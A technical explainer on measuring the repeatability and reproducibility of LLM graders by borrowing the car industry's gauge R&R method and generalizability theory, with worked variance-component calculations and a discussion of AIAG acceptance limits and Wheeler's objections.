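# Gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies for nondeterministic LLM graders

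## What a gauge study measures, and how a language model becomes the gauge

A gauge repeatability and reproducibility study (a gauge study) is an experiment that manufacturers run on their measuring instruments. Several people measure the same parts several times. An analyst then works out how much of the spread in the readings comes from real differences between the parts and how much comes from the measuring. The method developed in the American car industry, and with some adjustments it also works for a much newer kind of instrument, a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another AI system.

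Language models need this kind of check because they can grade the same text differently on different calls. Suppose a grading model rates the safety of a chatbot's answer about mixing cleaning products at 4 out of 5, then gives 4, 2, 5 and 4 when sent exactly the same request four more times. An evaluation that made only one call could have reported a 2, a 4 or a 5. If a rival chatbot's answer then gets a 3, nobody can tell from the two scores alone whether that answer is worse. The reported 4 is an approximate score from one call to one model under one wording of the instructions, and nobody knows how much it varies until the call is repeated.

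*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across a range of text-generation tasks and found ratings that were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Averaging over many responses reduces the inconsistency but does not remove it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran each LLM-graded metric ten times on 200 instances per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are about as wide as the gaps between neighbours in the ranking, so the ranking supports only broad tiers.

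### The factory study

*About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), from the documentation for the statistics package JMP, describes a study in which several randomly chosen operators each measure every part several times. The parts are a random sample from the whole range that the process produces. Wheeler (2021), in *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study*, gives the usual size as two or more operators, three to ten parts, and two or three trials per operator on each part. Wheeler's example has three operators, five parts and two trials, which makes thirty readings.

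Suppose the parts are steel shafts and the gauge is a micrometer. The thirty diameters will vary for several reasons. The shafts themselves differ, and this is what the factory wants to know about. But the same inspector, measuring the same shaft twice, may also get 20.01 mm and then 20.02 mm. One inspector may tighten the micrometer harder than the others and read low on every shaft. Another may read low only on shafts with a slight taper, because of where that inspector places the jaws. Statisticians call this last case an interaction, meaning that the effects of inspector and shaft do not simply add. Because every inspector measures every shaft, the analyst can estimate how much each source contributes to the total variance. Each contribution is called a variance component.

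Measurement error has to be judged against the variation between parts. An error of 0.01 mm is harmless if the shafts differ by 0.5 mm but far too large if they differ by 0.02 mm. The sample therefore has to cover the whole range of parts, because even an excellent micrometer would look useless if it were tested on five nearly identical shafts.

### Precision and accuracy

The standard vocabulary comes from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association. Wheeler traces the method to General Motors in the 1960s; the company revised it over the years and gave it to AIAG in 1989. At that time Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each had their own rules for checking suppliers, and a firm that sold to all three had to satisfy every set. According to the forewords to AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2002), the third edition of the resulting manual, the three companies agreed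 on a common text in 1990, which later served as a companion to QS-9000, their quality standard for suppliers. Most engineers learn the definitions in the fourth and latest edition, AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010).

Repeatability, in that edition, is the variation when one person measures the same feature of the same part several times with one instrument. Reproducibility is the variation between the averages that different people get when they measure the same part with the same instrument, though AIAG also allows the term to cover variation between environments or methods. Together they are the "R&R" in the study's name, and both concern precision, meaning how closely repeated readings agree.

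Accuracy is closeness to the true value. Bias is the difference between the average reading and a reference value. Nobody can know the true diameter of a shaft exactly, so engineers use the best available reference value, such as the average of several readings from a better instrument. The standards organisation ASTM (2022) defines stability as the absence of change, drift or erratic behaviour in bias over time.

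Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the gap between precision and accuracy with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings agree perfectly and are all wrong. An ordinary gauge study would not catch this error because it compares readings only with one another. If three inspectors share one badly zeroed micrometer, all their readings are off by the same amount, and the variance components can still look good. Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* that replication cannot resolve a bias that all the readings share. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the readings with a reference. This is a serious limit in safety work, because a grading model has perfect repeatability if, on every call, it passes every dangerous answer that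 ends with a polite disclaimer.

### The language model as an instrument

To build an LLM grader, someone writes a grading prompt, which is an instruction with a rubric, and adds a case, which consists of one prompt and the response from the system under test. A language model, called the judge model, takes this as input and writes a reply, and code extracts the verdict from the reply. "Grader" here means the whole assembly, including settings and code. This matches factory usage, since AIAG counts software, methods, people, environment and assumptions as parts of a measurement system. A script that misreads "not unsafe" as "unsafe" therefore contributes measurement error, just as the judge model does.

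Graders give their output in three forms. The first is a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The second is a pass/fail verdict, similar to the result of a factory go/no-go gauge, which either fits the part or does not. The third is a preference between two responses to the same prompt, where the item being measured is the pair.

The form of a grader's output changes what a gauge study finds. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade political texts in two ways, with 54,000 calls for each. When the models rated conservatism from 1 to 5, differences between the texts within a category made up 72.4% of the variance. When they had to choose between two texts, that share fell to 13.1%, and the unexplained residual rose from 9.1% to 31.4%. Messing attributes this to the forced choice, because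 a tiny disturbance flips the verdict when two texts are nearly level. The two set-ups also asked the question differently, so the contrast is not purely an effect of the output form.

The same request can give different answers because a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually draws from them at random. Turning that randomness off does not remove all the variation. Zhu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that shared servers process many customers' requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and that providers can change what runs behind a fixed model name.

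The factory terms then translate as follows.

| Factory study | LLM grader |
|---|---|
| Part | Case: one prompt and response |
| Feature, such as diameter | The quality that the rubric describes, such as harmfulness |
| Gauge | Grader: judge model, grading prompt, settings and code |
| Operator | Judge model or grading prompt, whichever the study varies |
| Trial | Repeat: a fresh call with nothing changed |
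| Repeatability | Spread of grades over repeats |
| Reproducibility | Spread of grades across judge models or grading prompts |
| Operator-by-part interaction | A gap between judge models that appears only on certain cases |
| Reference value | Reference label, usually from careful human review |
| Bias | Consistent departure from the reference labels |
| Drift | Change in that departure over time, for instance after a model update |

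Repeat readings are easier to take on text than on manufactured parts. The AIAG manual deals mainly with readings that an operator can replicate on each part, and makes special provision for destructive tests. Text does not wear out or expand in the heat. A fresh call to the model also carries no memory of the previous reading, whereas an inspector may well remember what the micrometer showed.

### Where the mapping strains

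The operator row is awkward because a grader has no clear separation between operator and gauge. An inspector and a micrometer are separate, so several inspectors can use the same micrometer. One can call the judge model the operator, since it reads and applies the rubric, but then the gauge is only a page of instructions. One can also call the judge model the gauge, which leaves no operator. Changing the judge model then means comparing two gauges, and a lab that only ever uses one grader can study only repeatability.

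The arithmetic is the same either way, but the choice determines which heading a given piece of variance falls under, so two published "reproducibility" figures may describe quite different experiments. It seems cleanest to treat the whole grader as the gauge and to say each time which component the researchers swapped. Any use of the method outside manufacturing requires a similar decision. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026), which has nothing to do with LLM graders, treats a randomised algorithm as the gauge, frequency bins of a pulse signal as the parts and regions of a person's face as the operators. The mathematics allows this assignment but doesn't single it out as the right one.

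A factory picks its operators at random to represent everyone who might use the gauge. Judge models rarely represent a wider group in this way. A lab tends to choose one model and keep it, so that model's peculiarities bias every grade without appearing as scatter in the lab's results. Using several judge models is not equivalent to using several independent inspectors either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) note in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that judge models may share training text and similar preference training, and so may all agree for the same wrong reason.

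Prompt wording has no clear factory counterpart. The closest is probably an item in the outline of NIST's *Gauge R & R studies*, which lists "gauges, parameter levels, configurations" among the things a study may have to vary. The "method" in AIAG's account of reproducibility is also close. But a micrometer still measures the shaft's diameter after a change of configuration, whereas rewording a rubric may change what is being measured. If one version tells the judge model to fail "harmful" responses and another to fail responses that "would help a layperson cause harm", the two versions measure different things, and the gap between their grades partly reflects the different definitions. Only rewordings that keep the meaning fixed give something like reproducibility in the factory sense, and deciding which ones do takes human judgement.

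### Generalizability theory, the same analysis from the classroom

Most researchers who split the variance of LLM grades by source took the method from educational testing rather than from factories. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out as generalizability theory in a 1972 book. Older test theory treated an exam mark as a true score plus a single error term, and generalizability theory splits that error by source. In an example from NCME's teaching slides, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), 100 people each write on four essay topics and two raters mark every essay. This is the crossed factory study with people in place of parts, raters in place of operators, and topic as an extra dimension. The same kind of calculation gives the variance components.

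The differences are mostly of purpose. A factory engineer wants to know whether a particular gauge is good enough for particular parts, while a test designer wants to know how far a mark would hold up if other raters had marked other essays. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the observed test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions, and a score as dependable only so far as it generalises back to that universe. The theory therefore includes a second stage, the design study, which uses the estimated components to project the error with a different number of raters or topics. It also treats any condition that can vary as a "facet", rather than having fixed roles for "operator" and "gauge", so it can include prompt wording, which fits badly into the factory scheme. That may be part of its appeal to people who work on LLM graders.

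One of Messing's experiments shows how close the two traditions are. It crossed 141 cases from a safety benchmark with three judge models, five wordings, three temperature settings (the control for randomness) and eight repeats, for 50,760 calls at a cost of about $12. This is effectively a gauge study, though it isn't called one. The largest component, at 43.9% of the variance, was the interaction between case and judge model, which corresponds to the operator-by-part interaction in a factory study. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is closer to the theory's original use in educational testing and compares human and LLM raters on an exam in Chinese language and culture.

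The theory leaves open what counts as the "part", the thing being measured. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) objects that both of these works use the single item as the part, which shows how good the labels are, although benchmarks are meant to measure whole AI systems.

Other researchers have borrowed different tools from the same field. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) graded the same responses repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and summarised the agreement with McDonald's omega, a coefficient for the internal consistency of tests. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the models test designers use to estimate examinees' ability and questions' difficulty.

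Direct use of the car industry's version is recent and partial. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 cite the AIAG manual. Zhu and Zhang tested whether a language model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right, and they fixed pass marks for the instrument before they began. The instrument failed, with rankings repeated within the same session correlating at 0.40 instead of the required 0.90. In a second campaign, byte-identical requests sent again the next day agreed at 0.78 instead of the required 0.99. Zhu and Zhang concede that their tasks came close to a worst case, with candidates so nearly level that noise could easily reorder them. They mainly borrow an order of work from industrial inspection, which is to measure the instrument's noise first and only then set a threshold that depends on it. They found no earlier use of this approach to set a pass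 mark in LLM evaluation.

Ba and colleagues instead borrow the split of variance, with items, judge models and deliberate disturbances (a swapped answer order, a stricter rubric) as the sources. They aim to flag individual panel verdicts that a person should review, rather than to pass or fail the grader. They take the probability of each verdict from the judge model's output probabilities instead of from repeated runs. Their observation counts work out to one reading per item, judge model and condition, so their model does not separately estimate repeatability in the factory sense.

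## Splitting the variance: the calculation step by step

A study can estimate repeatability separately only if the same judge model grades the same case more than once. In the simplest design that allows this, every judge model grades every case several times. Suppose a lab's grader scores the harmfulness of a response from 1 to 5. The lab picks 10 cases and 3 judge models, uses one grading prompt, and sends each case to each judge model 3 times, which gives 90 grades.

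### The model

SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure* (2018), the manual for one routine in the statistics package SAS, writes each reading in a gauge study as a sum of effects. With cases in place of parts and judge models in place of operators, the sum is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + C_i + J_j + (CJ)_{ij} + E_{ijk}$$

The grade $y_{ijk}$ comes from call $k$ to judge model $j$ on case $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $C_i$ is the difference between case $i$'s average grade, taken over judge models and calls, and $\mu$. $J_j$ is the general leniency or strictness of judge model $j$. The interaction $(CJ)_{ij}$ is any further departure specific to judge model $j$ on case $i$. $E_{ijk}$ is the difference between the grade from this call and the average grade from many identical calls.

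The model takes these effects to be independent, so their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{total} = \sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_{CJ} + \sigma^2_E$$

Only $\sigma^2_C$ reflects real differences between responses. The other three components make up the measurement error, with $\sigma^2_E$ as repeatability and $\sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_{CJ}$ as reproducibility.

Grades fit this model less well than diameters do. The calculation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which Stanford AIMS Lab considers usually defensible on scales with at least five roughly even categories. Pass/fail verdicts need their own summaries. The model also assumes the same repeat variance for all cases. In Messing's safety data, that variance ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so $\sigma^2_E$ is an average over cases with low and high repeat variance.

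### From mean squares to components

The variance of the three judge models' average grades overestimates the judge variance. Even if the models were equally strict overall, their averages would differ slightly, because grades vary randomly between calls and each model grades some cases unusually harshly or leniently.

Analysis of variance corrects for this with mean squares. For the judge models, the analyst takes each model's average over its 30 grades, squares its distance from the overall average, adds up the three squares, multiplies by 30 and divides by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of judge models minus one, or 2. The mean square for cases works the same way, but each average covers 9 grades and there are 9 degrees of freedom. For the interaction, the analyst averages the 3 grades in each combination of case and judge model (a cell) and measures how far that average lies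 from the value expected from the case and judge averages together. The repeat mean square is the ordinary variance within a cell, averaged over all 30 cells.

Each mean square has an expected value, the average it would take if the lab ran the whole study many times with fresh cases, judge models and calls. For $c$ cases, $m$ judge models and $r$ repeats, the expected values and the solved formulas, which JASP's *Type 2 & 3 Gauge r&R Study* also gives as working code, are:

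| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | $c-1$ | $\sigma^2_E + r\sigma^2_{CJ} + mr\sigma^2_C$ | $(MS_C - MS_{CJ})/mr$ |
| Judge models | $m-1$ | $\sigma^2_E + r\sigma^2_{CJ} + cr\sigma^2_J$ | $(MS_J - MS_{CJ})/cr$ |
| Interaction | $(c-1)(m-1)$ | $\sigma^2_E + r\sigma^2_{CJ}$ | $(MS_{CJ} - MS_E)/r$ |
| Repeats | $cm(r-1)$ | $\sigma^2_E$ | $MS_E$ |

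The judge row and the interaction row differ only by $cr\sigma^2_J$. Subtracting one mean square from the other therefore leaves the judge variance multiplied by the number of grades per judge model. Suppose the lab's 90 grades give these mean squares:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Calculation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9 | 15.35 | (15.35 − 0.50) / 9 | 1.65 |
| Judge models | 2 | 2.00 | (2.00 − 0.50) / 30 | 0.05 |
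| Interaction | 18 | 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.20) / 3 | 0.10 |
| Repeats | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The measurement error variance is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35, and the total variance is 2.00. The intraclass correlation is 1.65 / 2.00 = 0.825. Percent GRR compares standard deviations instead of variances, so it is 100 × √(0.35 / 2.00) = 41.8, which is above the car industry's common upper limit of 30.

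Those two results describe the same data, since percent GRR is always 100 times the square root of one minus the intraclass correlation. But the same error looks much smaller as 17.5% of the variance than as 41.8% of the standard deviation, so readers comparing published figures have to check which kind they are. Percentages of the standard deviation also can't be added. Repeatability alone gives 31.6% here and reproducibility alone gives 27.4%, but together they give 41.8%. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.59 points on the scale.

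The subtraction can change conclusions. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, tested it on judge models that choose between two responses. As a control, they used the same text for several nominally different prompts, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per cell, the uncorrected estimate for Alibaba's Qwen was still 0.0406 on their scale of verdict disagreement, and the correction brought it to −0.0053. When the prompts did differ, Qwen looked more sensitive to wording than Google's Gemma 3 before correction (0.025 against 0.019) but less sensitive afterward (0.005 against 0.018), because most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was noise between calls.

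### Adding the prompt wording

If the lab also writes several versions of the grading prompt, the model needs a wording effect $W_l$ and its interactions:

$$y_{ijlk} = \mu + C_i + J_j + W_l + (CJ)_{ij} + (CW)_{il} + (JW)_{jl} + (CJW)_{ijl} + E_{ijlk}$$

Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Expanded Gage R&R Study* has the same structure, with part, operator and one additional factor. The terms mean the following for a grader.

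| Term | Meaning for a grader |
|---|---|
| $C_i$ | Response $i$ really is more or less harmful than the average response |
| $J_j$ | Judge model $j$ is stricter or more lenient on everything |
| $W_l$ | Wording $l$ raises or lowers all grades, whichever judge model reads it |
| $(CJ)_{ij}$ | Judge model $j$ is unusually strict or lenient on this response |
| $(CW)_{il}$ | Wording $l$ moves the grade of this response more than it moves others |
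| $(JW)_{jl}$ | Wording $l$ makes this judge model stricter but has less effect on the others |
| $(CJW)_{ijl}$ | An oddity appears only with this response, judge model and wording together |
| $E_{ijlk}$ | The grade changes when the lab sends the identical request again |

The estimates still come from subtracting mean squares, but a main effect now takes more than one subtraction. With $w$ wordings, the judge component is

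$$\hat\sigma^2_J = \frac{MS_J - MS_{CJ} - MS_{JW} + MS_{CJW}}{cwr}$$

The judge mean square now contains both the case-by-judge and the judge-by-wording variance, so we subtract the mean squares for both interactions. Each of these also contains the repeat noise and the three-way interaction, so subtracting both removes that shared part twice. The last term adds it back once.

Using five wordings would increase the lab's calls from 90 to 450. Messing, who also varies temperature, estimates only two-way interactions and leaves higher-order ones in a residual term for the cell. Messing found statistically significant three-way interactions, but they were too small to matter.

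### What a single level hides

A study can't estimate the variance from a factor that it holds at one level. In the 90-grade example, every call uses the same wording, so $W$ is the same in every grade and becomes part of the overall average. The interactions with wording still affect the other estimates. The case-by-wording variance adds to the case variance, the judge-by-wording variance to the judge variance, and the three-way interaction variance to the case-by-judge variance.

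The addition to the case variance is the most misleading, because it counts error as signal. Suppose that 0.15 of the 1.65 in the example is really case-by-wording variance, that wording alone would add another 0.05, and that the remaining wording terms are zero. The lab still calculates an intraclass correlation of 0.825. A study with several wordings would give about 1.50 / 2.05 = 0.73, and percent GRR would rise from 42 to 52.

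Restricting the study to one judge model likewise makes the grader look better only because the study varies less of it. The judge's leniency becomes part of the overall average, and the 0.10 of interaction variance is counted as case variance. The lab would expect an intraclass correlation of 1.75 / 1.95 = 0.90 and a percent GRR of 32.

With one repeat, each cell holds a single grade, so the table's row for repeats has no degrees of freedom and the lab cannot separate repeat noise from the highest-order interaction in the model. In the example, the analyst would expect a combined 0.30 for interaction and repeats. The total error would still come to 0.35, so percent GRR would not change. But the lab could not tell whether to average over more calls or investigate why the judge models disagree about particular cases.

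*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* has this merged term among its seven components, where the one for person, task and rater together includes the residual. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used three runs per cell to avoid this merging. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells were byte-identical copies because the service that relayed the calls was reusing stored answers. The repeat variance was therefore zero until the response identifiers revealed the copying.

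### Crossed and nested designs

The lab's design is crossed, since every judge model grades every case. In a nested design, each level of one factor occurs with only one level of another. Repeats are always nested, because the third call to one judge model and the third call to another share only their number.

Nesting the cases within judge models makes the judge models very hard to compare. The same 90 calls could cover 30 cases, 10 for each judge model, but a model might then have a low average because it is strict or because it drew harmless cases. In the crossed study, the judge variance adds an expected 1.5 to a background of 0.50. In the nested version, the background includes the differences between cases and rises to 0.20 + 3 × (1.65 + 0.10) = 5.45, which is much larger than the same 1.5. The case-by-judge interaction also can't be separated from the case variance, because each case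 is graded by only one judge model.

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five systems each answered the same 80 two-turn questions ten times. The answers are necessarily nested within questions, because the fourth answer to one question does not correspond to the fourth answer to another. Five judge models then scored every answer, so judge models were crossed with answers. For the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the variance was 1.53 between questions, 0.27 between repeated answers and 0.95 between judge models. The residual variance, 1.49, is hard to interpret because it combines repeat noise in the judging with all the interactions.

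The statistical model has to match the layout of the experiment. If an analyst labels each question's answers 1 to 10 and the software treats "answer 4" as the same level across all questions, it will estimate an effect that cannot exist and assign the real variance between answers to other terms.

### Random and fixed factors

SAS calls a factor fixed if its levels are the entire population of interest, and random if they are a sample from a larger population the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. Cases are nearly always random, because the analyst wants to generalize beyond those ten responses, but judge models could be either.

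If the lab will always use these same three judge models, it can treat them as fixed and report three offsets instead of a variance. For example, offsets of +0.26, 0 and −0.26 from the overall mean would give a mean square of 2.00. If the lab wants to know how different its results could have been with another reasonable choice of judge model, it needs to treat the models as random and use the variance of 0.05.

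Messing treats cases and wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because researchers select judge models deliberately. Zhu and colleagues also use fixed offsets, measured from the average of their five-model panel. These offsets must sum to zero, so they exclude any bias that all five models share.

Treating judges as a random factor requires a describable population of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that, with unlimited questions on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, a single judge model could reach a reliability of at most 0.600 when the population included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the maximum was 0.798. The paper concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined without a stated population of judges, which seems right.

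Prompt wordings raise the same difficulty. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompts as a sample of commonly used strategies: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates document retrieval. Messing would treat at least the first two as separate design choices, since asking for step-by-step reasoning may change what the grader measures. The formulas work either way, so published figures for "prompt variance", like those for "reproducibility", may not be comparable.

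### Negative estimates and missing grades

Because the estimates come from subtraction, they can fall below zero. If the judge mean square in the example had been 0.35, the judge component would have been (0.35 − 0.50) / 30 = −0.005. A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes be too low, which can put it below zero when the true variance is zero or very small. Outliers or a model that doesn't suit the data can also cause negative estimates. SAS describes setting them to zero as common practice once the analyst is satisfied with the model, and Minitab does so automatically.

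Replacing a negative variance estimate with zero is harmless in a single report. Across many studies or cases, it biases the average upward because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the high ones unchanged. Feng and colleagues keep their negative values for this reason. A sensible compromise is to publish the raw estimate and use zero in later calculations.

The mean-square formulas also assume the same number of grades in every cell. Real studies lose grades when a judge model declines to answer or its reply doesn't parse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had to drop a judge model from one part of its analysis because so many of its replies were empty. With gaps in the data, the formulas no longer hold, and different methods can disagree badly. In a SAS example with 16 unbalanced readings, one interaction component comes out as 27.4, −35.5, 0 or 27.0, depending on the method.

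The usual choice for unbalanced data is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variance components that make the observed grades most probable, but it ignores the information used to estimate the overall mean and any fixed effects, so it tends to underestimate the components. REML first removes those fixed parts and then fits the variances to what remains. In the SAS example, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the variance of the factor with only two levels at 724, while REML estimates it at 1,464. With balanced data and no negative estimates, REML gives the same answer as the mean squares.

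Messing uses REML through the R package lme4. For the lab's study, the model would be `grade ~ 1 + (1|case) + (1|judge) + (1|case:judge)`, and replacing `(1|judge)` with `judge` would treat the judge models as fixed effects. REML does not correct for missing grades when their absence is related to their value. If a judge model refuses to grade the most dangerous responses, the remaining grades understate how much the cases differ, and may also understate how much the judge models differ.

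### How uncertain the components are

Three judge models give only two degrees of freedom, too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a mean square with 2 degrees of freedom runs from 0.27 to 39.5 times the observed value. With 60 degrees of freedom, it runs from 0.72 to 1.48 times the observed value. The repeat component in the example has 60 degrees of freedom, so its estimate of 0.20 is fairly precise, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.30.

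The judge component is calculated from the difference between two mean squares, so its interval is harder to calculate. SAS gives formulas for the modified large-sample method, which starts from an approximate interval and adjusts it to be exact in certain special cases. For the judge models in the example, where the estimate was 0.05, these formulas give an interval from −0.003 to 2.61, and the analyst raises the lower limit to zero. The standard deviation of strictness between judge models could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale.

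Factory studies have the same problem. In one that SAS reproduces, three operators each measured the thermal performance of ten modules three times. The operator variance was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 25.75. SAS recommends a simulation-based method because its intervals are generally more accurate and narrower, but here it gave a higher upper limit of 29.93.

The uncertainty carries over into the summary figures. The same SAS formulas give an interval from 0.32 to 0.95 for the intraclass correlation of 0.825, and from 23 to 82 for the percent GRR of 41.8. The lab therefore cannot tell from its ninety grades whether its grader's percent GRR is above or below 30.

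Some software offers the Satterthwaite method for calculating an interval for the sum of several components. Analyse-it's *Variance components* warns that these intervals can be far too narrow when the factors have very different numbers of levels, such as hundreds of cases and three judge models. A Bayesian analysis, like the one in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, produces intervals directly from the probability distribution of the components. But with only three judge models, the upper ends of these intervals will depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumption about how much judge models differ.

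More cases and repeats hardly improve the estimate of the variance between judge models. With unlimited numbers of both, the lab would know exactly how strict its three judge models are, but it would still have only three draws from the population. A variance estimate of 0.05 would then have an interval from 0.014 to 1.97. Ten judge models would narrow that to between 0.02 and 0.17, provided they were independent draws.

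A lab limited to three judge models can learn more by treating them as fixed. With the 90 grades in the example, it can estimate the difference in strictness between any two models chosen in advance to within about 0.38 of a point. That is precise enough to detect a half-point difference, but it gives no information about a fourth model.

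## What manufacturers accept, and whether their limits transfer

The lab in the worked example has a percent GRR of 41.8 and must decide whether its grader is good enough to use. Car makers and their suppliers have standard limits from AIAG, which considers a percent GRR under 10 generally acceptable for gauges that monitor a manufacturing process. Between 10 and 30, a gauge may be acceptable for some applications, depending on how important the measurement is and what the gauge, rework and repairs cost. The customer should approve its use. Over 30 is unacceptable, and the factory should make every effort to improve the gauge. Some software adds finer bands. JMP, for instance, calls 11 to 20 adequate and 21 to 30 marginally acceptable.

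AIAG warns against using these figures alone to accept or reject a gauge, since the precision a gauge needs depends on its use. A room thermostat can have a percent GRR of up to 30 and still keep people comfortable, but a laboratory where small temperature changes affect the results needs a thermostat with a lower percent GRR.

### Distinct categories and tolerance

AIAG's second requirement is that a gauge should separate the parts into at least five distinct categories. The number of distinct categories is

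$$ndc = 1.41 \times \frac{\sigma_{parts}}{\sigma_{error}}$$

rounded down, with a minimum of one. It is the number of non-overlapping 97% confidence intervals that fit across the expected variation of the parts. A gauge with two categories can only split parts into high and low, as Minitab's *What is the number of distinct categories?* explains, and a third category adds a middle group. The lab's grader has 1.41 × √(1.65 / 0.35) = 3.06, which rounds down to three. It gives grades from 1 to 5 but reliably separates only low, middle and high harmfulness.

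The number of categories adds no information to percent GRR, because both depend only on the ratio of part variation to error. If $g$ is percent GRR divided by 100, the number of categories is $1.41\sqrt{1/g^2 - 1}$ before rounding. Five categories therefore require a percent GRR of about 27 or less, so a gauge at 29 passes on percent GRR but fails on categories. Minitab's *Gage This or Gage That?* points out that if the requirement were lowered to four categories, a gauge at 32 would pass on categories but fail on percent GRR.

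AIAG's own example falls into this gap. Three people measured ten parts three times each, the same layout as the lab's 90 grades. Analysis of variance gave a percent GRR of 27.9 and four categories, and AIAG still declares the gauge acceptable for process control in its sample report. An older method, which uses ranges instead of variances, gave 26.7 and five categories from the same readings. The estimates were also very uncertain. The estimated standard deviation of the measurement error was 0.302, with 90% confidence limits of 0.237 and 1.033. If part variation is held at its estimate, those limits give a percent GRR of 22 to 70.

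When a factory uses a gauge to check parts against a specification, it can compare the error with the tolerance, which is the distance between the upper and lower specification limits (USL and LSL). The precision-to-tolerance ratio is

$$\frac{P}{T} = \frac{6\,\sigma_{error}}{USL - LSL}$$

Six standard deviations cover 99.73% of a normal distribution. Older reports used 5.15, which covers 99% and gives the same gauge a lower ratio. In an example from JMP that follows AIAG's guidance, the specification allows 5 units either side of the target and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.47, so the ratio of six standard deviations to the 10-unit range is 0.28. The parts have a standard deviation of 1 unit, so percent GRR is about 43. By the usual limits, this gauge is conditionally acceptable for checking parts against the specification but unacceptable for monitoring the process.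 Some companies set their own limits. Apple Rubber, which makes rubber seals, requires a ratio of at most 0.20 and at least five categories.

### Converting between the scales

Readers who meet a reliability figure for a grader will usually see an intraclass correlation, not a percent GRR. The table converts between them.

| Percent GRR | Error as share of variance | Intraclass correlation | Distinct categories | AIAG's verdict |
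|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 | 14 | Upper end of acceptable |
| 27 | 7% | 0.93 | 5 | Conditional |
| 30 | 9% | 0.91 | 4 | Conditional, but too few categories |
| 42 (the worked example) | 17.5% | 0.825 | 3 | Unacceptable |
| 45 | 20% | 0.80 | 2 | Unacceptable |
| 71 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | Unacceptable |

Test developers often accept a reliability of 0.80, which is equivalent to a percent GRR of about 45. The lab's grader therefore has more measurement error than car manufacturers accept, but not more than many psychology journals would.

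### Wheeler's objections

The statistician Donald Wheeler has campaigned against these limits for decades. *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011) argues that the method has fundamental problems that nobody has corrected since General Motors developed it. He had presented most of the argument to AIAG's working group in 1992. By his account, the group gave the paper an award but changed very little.

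One objection is that percentages of the total standard deviation don't add up to 100%. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) gives an example in which three operators measured five parts twice. Repeatability was 28.4% of the total standard deviation, reproducibility 15.2% and the parts 94.7%, which add up to 138%. Repeatability and reproducibility combined were 32.2% of the standard deviation, which fails AIAG's limits, but only 10.4% of the variance. An engineer who reads "32%" as the gauge's share of the variation will overestimate that share about threefold.

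SPC for Excel also finds no rationale for the 10% and 30% limits. Software often expresses them as 1% and 9% of variance, but these are the same unexplained numbers squared. The verdict can also depend on the method of calculation. Analysis of variance puts the same gauge at about 29%, just inside the conditional band.

Wheeler's alternative starts from what the gauge has to detect. A control chart plots successive averages from a process, and a point more than three standard errors from the centre line counts as a warning that the process has changed. Measurement error adds scatter, so a real shift looks smaller by a factor equal to the square root of the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.80, a shift of three standard errors looks like one of 2.68. Each new average then has about a 38% chance of crossing the line, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is 99%. Minitab's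 *Is my measurement system acceptable?* lists the four classes that Wheeler defines in this way:

| Class | Intraclass correlation | Percent GRR | Loss of signal | Chance of a warning within ten averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0 to 45 | Less than 11% | 99% or more |
| Second | 0.50 to 0.80 | 45 to 71 | 11 to 29% | 88 to 99% |
| Third | 0.20 to 0.50 | 71 to 89 | 29 to 55% | 40 to 88% |
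| Fourth | 0.00 to 0.20 | Over 89 | More than 55% | 3 to 40% |

The lab's grader, at 0.825, and the gauge that SPC for Excel analysed are both in the First Class. Wheeler's boundaries and AIAG's limits are all round numbers, but only Wheeler's come with stated consequences, which let a user decide whether, for example, an 88% chance of a warning is enough.

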